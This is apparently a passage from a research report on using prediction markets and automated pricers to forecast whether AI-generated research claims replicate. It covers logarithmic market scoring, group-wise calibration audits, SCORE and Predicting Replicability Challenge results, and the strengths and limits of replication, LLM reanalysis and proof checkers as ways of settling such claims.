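Aitchison and colleagues used newer models to find the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. It had two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate alone, but it was the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points,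 because their forecasts were so similar.

The team chose the best combination and scored it on the same 113 questions, and reported no confidence intervals, so the exact figures may not hold up elsewhere. An operator should still compare candidate pricers' forecasts before paying for several of them. Disagreement is useful only if the pricers are also reasonably accurate, since random forecasts would differ too.

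### How the market maker sets the price

Prediction markets with few traders often use an automated market maker based on the logarithmic market scoring rule. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes it as a scoring rule that traders share. Anyone can replace the current probability with her own. When the claim settles, she receives the score of her probability minus the score of the one she replaced. If she moves the price from p to p′, her profit is

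- b × ln(p′ / p) if the claim holds up,
- b × ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p)) if it fails.

A negative result is a loss, and in practice she pays her largest possible loss in advance by buying contracts. The operator chooses the number b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price.

Under this rule, a trader who cares only about her expected profit from the trade does best by moving the price to the probability she believes. She doesn't need to find anyone to take the other side. The operator subsidizes the trading, up to a fixed limit. If the price starts at 0.50 and b = 100, the operator can lose at most 100 × ln 2 = $69.3, however many people trade.

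The contract in the running example should pay nothing. Suppose the price starts at 0.50, with b = 100, and the AI traders overlook the double use of the judge and believe that the claim has an 80% chance. One human trader has noticed the flaw and knows that the contract will fail. She has about $98 to risk, which is enough to move the price to 0.30. These figures are our own arithmetic from the rule:

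| Trade | Cost | Profit if the claim holds up | Profit if the claim fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI traders move the price from 0.50 to 0.80 | $91.6 | $47.0 | −$91.6 |
| The human trader moves it from 0.80 to 0.30 | $98.1 | −$98.1 | $125.3 |

When AI traders share the same belief, their number doesn't affect how far they push the price. If they all think a claim is 80% likely to be true, the first with enough money moves the price to 0.80 and the others see no reason to trade. The price doesn't show whether one trader or a hundred would push it back if it moved.

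### Paying outsiders to correct the price

The main reply to worries about shared errors in markets is that someone who notices the error can profit by correcting the price, whereas someone who notices a blind spot shared by AI reviewers can only complain. In the table, she can earn $125.3 from the correction. About $34 of that comes from the operator's subsidy, and the rest comes from the traders who made the mistake. The price can therefore be corrected even if most traders are wrong, provided that someone with money sees the error.

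However, the reply depends on how claims are settled. If an AI system with the same blind spot settles the claim, she loses $98.1 even though she is right. If an outside test settles only some claims, her expected profit depends on how many it settles.

Suppose the operator settles 2% of claims, chosen at random, and refunds all trades on the others. Her expected profit falls to 0.02 × $125.3 = $2.5. At the SCORE programme's rate of roughly one in twelve, it would be about $10. If finding the flaw takes an hour of her time, worth say $50, the operator would have to settle at least 40% of claims for her to break even. She also couldn't use her $98.1 until the operator settled the claim or refunded the trade.

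Three things could make correction worthwhile even at 2%.

Raising b to 2,000 increases her expected profit from the same price change to about $50. The operator could lose up to $1,386 on a settled claim, but so few claims are settled that this averages at most about $28 per claim in the market. The main obstacle is her budget, because the trade now costs almost $2,000.

Finding a flaw is worth more when it appears in many papers, and a shared blind spot would let that happen. If sixty claims share the double use of the judge and each trades at 0.80, she can bet against all of them for a total expected profit of about $150. But the bets would tie up almost $5,900, and there is a 30% chance that none of the claims settles. She would also need a cheap way to identify the sixty papers, such as published maps of the judgements behind them.

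The search could also become cheaper. An AI reviewer might read a paper for less than $2.50, and a trader could run one on every claim in the market. This would only catch an error if the reviewer didn't share the blind spot, though, and no such reviewer is available for errors that all current models make.

Human outsiders may also be less independent than they look, since they can ask the same models for advice. Spiro tested for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Community forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but movement towards the true outcome could explain this, and the effect that remained after accounting for it was not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so the result does little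 to rule out such an effect among other traders.

### Whether AI traders learn from the correction

After the human trader moves the price to 0.30, the AI traders have to decide how to interpret her trade. If they infer that she knows something they don't, they leave the price alone, and anyone who relies on it benefits immediately, even if the claim never settles. If they still think the claim has an 80% chance of being true, they buy until the price is back at 0.80.

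Pushing the price back up would cost the mistaken traders $125.3 if the claim failed, and the human trader could then sell to them again for the same profit. If they kept making this mistake, they would eventually run out of money when every claim settles, but when the operator refunds 98% of trades, they get their money back on most claims and can keep pushing the price back to the wrong level for a long time. The human trader needs another $98.1 for each new attempt to correct it.

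In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether AI traders can infer what other traders know from the trades those traders make. Three traders took turns in a market that used the logarithmic scoring rule. The contract depended on three yes-or-no facts, and each trader knew only some of them. Together, the traders always knew enough to determine the contract's value, and each knew which facts the others had seen.

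There were four versions of the task:

- **Easy:** Each trader knows one fact, and the contract pays if at least two are yes. All three are yes, so a trader needs to work out only one other fact.
- **Medium:** The contract pays only if all three facts are yes. The third trader's fact is no, so that trader knows the answer outright.
- **Hard:** The rule is the same as in Medium, but all three facts are yes, so a trader has to work out both of the others.
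- **Very hard:** Each trader knows the two facts that belong to the others, and the contract pays if exactly two are yes. All three are yes, so it pays nothing.

In the easy version, the first trader sees a yes and should move the price to 0.75. The second trader also sees a yes, can infer the first one from the price, and should move the price to 1. The very hard version requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first two traders should both leave it at 0.50, and the third has to work out what each would have done after seeing different facts.

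Galanis ran the first 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight mostly small or older models, and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is how often the final price was within 0.10 of the correct value:

| Version | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

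The perfect score in the medium version is limited evidence of inference because the trader who knew the answer always traded last. The final price could be right even if the other two had learned nothing. The easy version is a better test, and the April models did fairly well on it. None of their easy markets ended with a price more than 0.90 from the correct value, which is how Galanis defines "confidently wrong".

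In the very hard version, the stronger models mostly failed by leaving the price near 0.50 rather than by being confidently wrong. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of markets ended confidently wrong, compared with 10.4% in April. The share that ended within 0.10 of 0.50 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. A trader loses less money when the price ends near 0.50, but a funder who consults that price learns nothing from it. Galanis compares the limit on the models' reasoning with experiments on people, who also rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

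These results probably overstate how well AI traders would learn from each other's trades in a replication market. Galanis's traders knew that the others held genuine information. The AI traders in the running example don't know whether the seller has found a flaw or made a mistake, and they conclude from their own reading of the paper that she is wrong. To infer the flaw from her trade, they would have to trust a stranger's bet over their own analysis.

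She could help by posting a comment that explains the flaw. Allowing public comments made no detectable difference to accuracy in Galanis's markets, but the traders there had a reason to hide what they knew, and their private notes were on average twice as long as their public comments. They also couldn't check another trader's claims about private facts, whereas an AI trader can check a comment about the double use of model B against the paper. The human trader has good reason to sell first and explain afterwards, because a convincing explanation would lower the price before she sold.

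## Checking prices against evidence from outside the models

When few claims settle, traders earn little by correcting a shared error, so the operator may have to pay for the search for such errors. Replicating some claims and comparing their overall success rate with the average price can miss these errors, because the two can match perfectly even when the pricers badly overprice one group of claims.

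### How good calibration can hide a blind spot

Suppose a market prices 1,000 claims at 0.80 each. Of these, 900 have no serious flaw and replicate 85% of the time. The other 100 share a flaw that every pricer overlooks, and they replicate only 35% of the time. If someone tested all the claims, about 765 of the 900 and 35 of the 100 would replicate, for a total of 800, or 80%. The market looks calibrated because the overall rate matches the price, even though the flawed claims are overpriced by 0.45 and the others underpriced by 0.05.

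The Brier score gives little warning either. This market scores 0.16, and it would score about 0.14 if its prices accounted for the flaw (0.35 and 0.85 for the two groups). An operator who sees only the 0.16 can't know that a better score was possible.

An operator can also create this pattern by accident. Suppose the pricers initially price every claim at 0.85, and the operator notices that only 80% replicate. Lowering every price by 0.05 corrects the average, but the sound claims are then priced too low and the flawed ones are still priced far too high.

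### Auditing prices by group

A better audit groups the claims by generator, model family and type of method. The operator then draws claims at random from each group, has them replicated, and compares each group's replication rate with its average price.

Ten replications can be enough to expose a large error. Five or fewer of the ten will succeed about 91% of the time if the true rate in the flawed group is 35%, but only 3% of the time if the price of 0.80 is right. But ten replications are too few for the operator to work out what the price should be. If three succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

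An operator who audits more groups will get more false alarms. With twenty correctly priced groups and ten replications in each, there is a 49% chance that at least one group has five or fewer successes. Running ten more replications in any suspicious group largely solves this. A correctly priced group would have so few successes both times only about once in 900 audits, while the flawed group would do so 82% of the time.

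Each replication can count towards several groups. With six generators and ten types of method, ten replications for every combination would take 600. If the operator instead spreads 100 replications evenly across methods and generators, each method gets ten and each generator gets about seventeen. However, a flaw that appears only when one generator uses one method would be hard to see in the overall results for that generator or that method.

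An audit like this is a poor way to find small errors. It would need about 530 replications to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that a group priced at 0.80 really replicates 75% of the time. The paired price comparisons described earlier can detect a self-preference of a few cents with far fewer resources.

The operator should also use equally sensitive replications in every group. A replication with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect will miss one real effect in ten, and smaller replications will miss more. A group with smaller replications could therefore look overpriced only because more of its real effects were missed.

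### Finding a group that nobody has labelled

These calculations assume that the operator knows which 100 claims share the flaw. In practice nobody has labelled them, and grouping the claims the wrong way can hide the flaw completely. For example, if the flawed claims come equally from five generators, each generator's 200 claims will replicate at exactly 80%, so comparing generators will not reveal the flaw.

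Grouping claims by method helps only partly if the category is too broad. Suppose 250 of the claims, including all 100 flawed ones, depend on an LLM judge to measure the result. These 250 claims replicate 65% of the time. If the operator tried to replicate ten of them, five or fewer would succeed only 25% of the time. The operator would need about sixty attempts for a good chance of noticing the problem.

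Planted errors can suggest narrower groups of claims to replicate. AI reviewers catch some kinds of planted error far more often than others, so claims with the kinds that a market's pricers miss are good candidates. For example, if the pricers overlook the double use of a judge, the operator can search the maps of judgements for every claim with that flaw and replicate ten of them. This method is limited to flaws that somebody has already thought of.

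Human specialists can find flaws that nobody has listed. The operator could give them claims that all the AI pricers price highly, or that human traders price far lower than the AI pricers do, and ask for the most likely reason each would fail. The specialists don't have to be right, because the replications will test their suspicions.

Past failures are useful too, as long as the operator tests any pattern found in them on new claims. Suppose ten claims have failed, and a specialist checks their papers for fifty features that each appear in a third of all papers. On average, about one of the fifty features will appear in seven or more of the ten papers by chance alone.

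Part of the budget should still go to claims drawn at random from the whole market, since every other method depends on someone suspecting a problem first. In a random sample of 100 claims from the example, about ten would have the flaw, and they would account for six or seven of the twenty failures. Anyone who read the twenty failed papers closely would have a good chance of spotting the flaw.

### Human and machine forecasts in SCORE

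The largest test of replication forecasts comes from the SCORE programme, which published its main results in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 papers, and 49% replicated successfully by the most common criterion, a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. The average correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

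Two groups of people had made forecasts. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded contracts. In repliCATS, they discussed each claim in small groups, and a formula combined their estimates. The announcement reports success rates of 78% for Replication Markets and 76% for repliCATS, "by best performing metric".

These figures overstate the accuracy of both methods because they come from each method's best metric, which nobody can identify until the results are in. The preprint behind them, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, reports that Replication Markets classified a median of 73% of claims correctly (range 68% to 76%) and repliCATS a median of 68% (range 59% to 78%). The ranges suggest that the announcement swapped the two methods' best results.

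The preprint's sample was also small, at 37 replications, so the 73% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 85%. Classification accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, since prices of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as correct if the claim replicates. Given one claim that replicated and one that failed, both methods ranked the successful claim higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is better evidence that the forecasts contain real information.

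Three automated systems did worse, and none was consistently effective. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that their developers had built them to predict human experts' assessments. The systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that failed. An operator who trains a pricer on expert opinion could get the same result, and checking the pricer against more expert opinion would not reveal the problem.

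One of the three systems was a market of trading programs from Pennsylvania State University, where Chakravorti and colleagues also ran live markets in April 2023. The programs were betting rules, not LLMs. In markets without people, they priced all 30 test claims between 0.61 and 0.76, and 17 of the claims replicated. The average price was 0.67 for the claims that replicated and 0.66 for those that failed, so the prices were almost no help in telling the two groups apart.

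For 15 of the claims, the team also ran markets with only human traders and markets that mixed people and programs. Seven of these claims failed to replicate and eight succeeded. The table is calculated from the published prices.

| Traders | Failed claims priced below 0.50 | Successful claims priced above 0.50 | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 4 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 0.244 |
| People and programs | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 0.258 |
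| Programs only | 0 of 7 | 8 of 8 | 0.262 |

The people-only markets correctly identified four failed claims, but all four ended above 0.50 in the mixed markets. The programs may have held the prices up, since each program had $500 to spend and each person had only $25. The previous section described this danger of well-funded traders sharing an error.

But fifteen claims are too few to rank the three kinds of market, and none of the Brier scores is far from the baseline of 0.25. Chakravorti and colleagues read the results across all six fields more favourably, concluding that mixed markets generally matched or beat the programs alone, except in marketing and education.

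### Three rounds of automated forecasts

The Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public competition run by the Center for Open Science (COS), gives newer evidence about automated prediction. COS gave teams the text of each claim, details of its article and, where available, the claim's effect size and p-value. Teams could use any automated method, including LLMs.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
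| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with results | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

In Round 1, no team beat the 0.25 baseline. The teams then received the Round 1 outcomes as extra training data, and every team beat the baseline in Round 2. The median share of correct classifications rose from 51% to 63%. These comparisons use each team's best set of predictions, which, again, nobody could have picked in advance.

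The improvement was modest. In Round 2, scores still clustered around 0.5 for claims that failed to replicate and around 0.6 for those that replicated. The Center for Open Science considered the scores for the failed claims too high, and suggested that automated forecasts would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research.

Round 3 was a harder test because its claims came from a separate project on health behaviour, while all the earlier claims came from SCORE. The teams still ranked claims fairly well, but the highest-scoring claims replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have anchored on the earlier replication rates, which were up to nine points higher. If so, an automated pricer trained on settled claims from one field could overprice claims throughout a new field. With only 41 claims, some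 of the decline could also be due to chance.

COS has reported how well each team did but not whether the teams failed on the same claims. Whether they did matters more for a market than the number of teams below 0.25, because fifteen accurate entries with a shared blind spot would leave the same claims overpriced. COS has promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026.

Anyone with the individual scores could start by counting the failed claims that nearly every team rated above a threshold such as 0.70. A higher count than the teams' separate error rates predict would suggest a shared problem. As with error correlations, human forecasts of the same claims would help distinguish a blind spot from replications that failed by chance.

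### What human-written claims leave untested

People wrote all the papers in SCORE, which were published from 2009 to 2018, so self-preference was not the cause when a pricer did badly on these claims. The results also could not show whether a pricer overlooks errors that its own model makes when writing papers.

The warning signs may differ as well. An unreliable human study often has a small sample and a p-value just below 0.05, and an automated forecaster can learn to look for both. An AI research agent can easily run an experiment on thousands of examples, so its paper may show neither sign even if it has a flaw such as using the same judge twice. A pricer that learned from human failures might rate such a paper very highly.

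The proportion of AI-generated claims that replicate is also unknown. A market could start by trying to replicate 100 of them, chosen at random, along with 100 human-written claims on similar questions. The results would show whether the pricers' calibration on human-written claims carries over to AI-generated ones, and would give the operator an initial list of failures to study.

### Predicting the results of AI research

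Some forecasting studies are closer in subject to the running example because they ask models to predict which AI methods will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a system two research ideas with the same goal and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They extracted the ideas and results from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. After training on 6,000 pairs, a version of GPT-4.1 that could search older papers chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 test pairs.

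Models without this training scored close to 50%, and Wen and colleagues concluded that they did no better than guessing. That conclusion depends on a strict scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea with the pair in both orders. Under this rule, a model that guesses afresh each time would score 25%, while one that guesses once and keeps its choice would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training. If reversing the order changed its answer in 30% of pairs, for example, it was right in almost three quarters of the rest.

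On 45 pairs from language research, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, while majority votes among five human experts were right 48.9% of the time. Experts may therefore be less useful for predicting which method will win than for finding flaws in a finished experiment.

A further test used unpublished ideas. An LLM agent wrote about half of them and human researchers wrote the rest. Other researchers then spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The trained system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), but with so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 78%. Each pair also compared a new idea with an established baseline, so if most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the baseline would have scored above 50% too.

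A follow-up from May 2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan), suggests that even a small model can learn the task, but that the skill may not transfer well. It applies the same strict scoring to 11,488 pairs built from public leaderboards. A trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Another trained version scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues.

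Mule and colleagues then tried 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Their best trained model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both did better than guessing afresh each time, but the trained model lost most of its advantage. An operator should therefore retest a specialised pricer whenever the market adds a new field.

The same version of the model did best on both outside tests, but its explanations were often poor. Some, for instance, were that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Correct choices are therefore weak evidence that a model has understood why a method works.

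In most of these tests, the "right" answer is the result that a paper or leaderboard reported. If that result is wrong, a model that predicts it still scores well. In the running example, a forecaster trained on such data could learn that methods like model A's produce a 20% cut, because papers that use judges like model B keep reporting one. It would then be better at predicting what papers report than at predicting what human fact-checkers would find.

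### How much a settlement depends on a model

A price can be no more trustworthy than the result the operator compares it with. The table lists four kinds of settlement and where a model's judgement can still affect the outcome.

| Settlement | What it tests | What may still depend on a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | Whether a formal statement has a valid proof | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
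| New data, with people or instruments measuring the outcome | Whether the finding recurs | Little, if people also design the test |
| New data, with an LLM agent running the replication | Whether the finding recurs | The choice of data, the analysis and possibly the measurement |
| LLM reanalysis of existing data | Whether the data support the claim | Every step of the analysis, and any labels that a model put in the data |

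New data are the best general test of an empirical claim, but the test needs a rule for what counts as success. For SCORE's figure of 49%, success meant a significant effect in the original direction. The average effect was less than half its original size, so a contract that also required the effect to be nearly as large as first reported would probably have paid out less often.

New data also give no protection if the replication repeats the original measurement error, for example by using model B as the judge again. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests whether LLM agents can replicate claims from social and behavioural science when they have to find a new sample of data themselves. Such agents could make far more settlements affordable, but one that runs on the generator's model might choose unsuitable data or a flawed analysis for the same reasons the generator did.

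**Reanalysis by an LLM.** Having a model reanalyse the existing data is much cheaper. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, a study they preregistered in June 2026. For each of 180 SCORE studies, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and one claim, and had it write and run its own analysis five times without the original code.

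The model produced a usable estimate for 169 studies and reached the paper's conclusion in 80% of them. Its effect size came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%. On the 82 studies that human analysts had already reanalysed, the model reached the paper's conclusion 95% of the time, and the analysts did so 83% of the time.

The higher figure doesn't show that the model was the better analyst. It might have followed the original study too closely, since its estimates correlated more strongly with the published ones (0.46) than with the human analysts' (0.11). Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the human analysts could choose their own approach, while the model had instructions to test the specific claim. Anchoring on the methods section probably doesn't explain the result, because the model recovered the published effect size about as often when it saw only the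 abstract. Some of the papers may also have been in its training data, although a memorisation test and a reading of its reasoning found no sign that it had copied results.

An operator could test whether a model agrees with claims too readily by scrambling the data so that the effect disappears. A model that still supports the claim is unfit to settle contracts. Using several models is a weaker check. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 reached the papers' conclusions in 81% and 83% of studies, similar to Claude's rate, but similar totals don't show whether the three models were wrong about the same papers.

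Choosing between reanalysis and new data to settle a market could greatly change how well calibrated it looks. If a market priced every SCORE claim at 0.80, it would seem perfectly calibrated when settled by the model's reanalysis, but about 31 points too optimistic when settled by new data. This gap is only a rough guide, because the percentages for reanalysis and new data come from different sets of papers and some of the reanalyses used data from replications. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend their method for screening, not as a substitute for expert judgement.

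Reanalysis also can't detect a measurement error already in the data, such as model B's wrong verdicts in the running example. Many papers can't be reanalysed at all because their data isn't available. SCORE found data for only 24% of 600 papers. A market for AI-generated claims could require every generator to supply its data, though.

Keeping people in charge of a reanalysis seems sensible for now. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of teams checking social science papers, found that people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

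Proof checkers such as Lean depend least on a model's judgement, because neither the author's persuasiveness nor the pricer's blind spots can affect the result. Some AI-generated research can already be settled this way. OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and some of them have formal proofs. The others still need readers who can find errors.

Even with a formal proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the claim. Suppose a paper claims that a method works for every network, but the formal version assumes a condition that no network can meet. The checker will accept the proof, because any statement about all such networks is true when there are none. If one model writes the translation and a related model approves it, both may miss the extra condition. A human mathematician can usually catch it with little effort, since the statement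 and its definitions tend to be much shorter than the proof.

### Claims without an outside test

Some claims can't settle in any of these ways before people need the answer. Nobody can safely test whether the results of experiments on today's AI systems hold for a much more powerful one. A claim about an intervention's effects over twenty years will settle too late for most decisions. Claims about a single past event, such as why one company's training run failed, may never settle, because nobody can collect a new sample. The same is true of claims about a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn.

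Other claims depend on interpretation. Researchers might agree about everything a model did in an experiment and still disagree about whether it amounted to deception, and more data wouldn't resolve that. A panel could vote, but the price would then be a forecast of the panel's opinion.

The operator can sometimes replace such a claim with a narrower one. Nobody can yet test "this training method will keep future models honest", but a contract on "this training method cuts false statements by at least 10% in the developer's next model" can settle within a year or so. The narrower contract is less informative about the question people care about, and traders may disagree about how much its result should change their view of the broader claim.

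If no narrower claim will do, the operator can publish the price with a label saying that prices of this kind haven't been tested against outside evidence. The label is needed even if the pricers have a good record on testable claims, because they may have a blind spot that affects only untestable ones.
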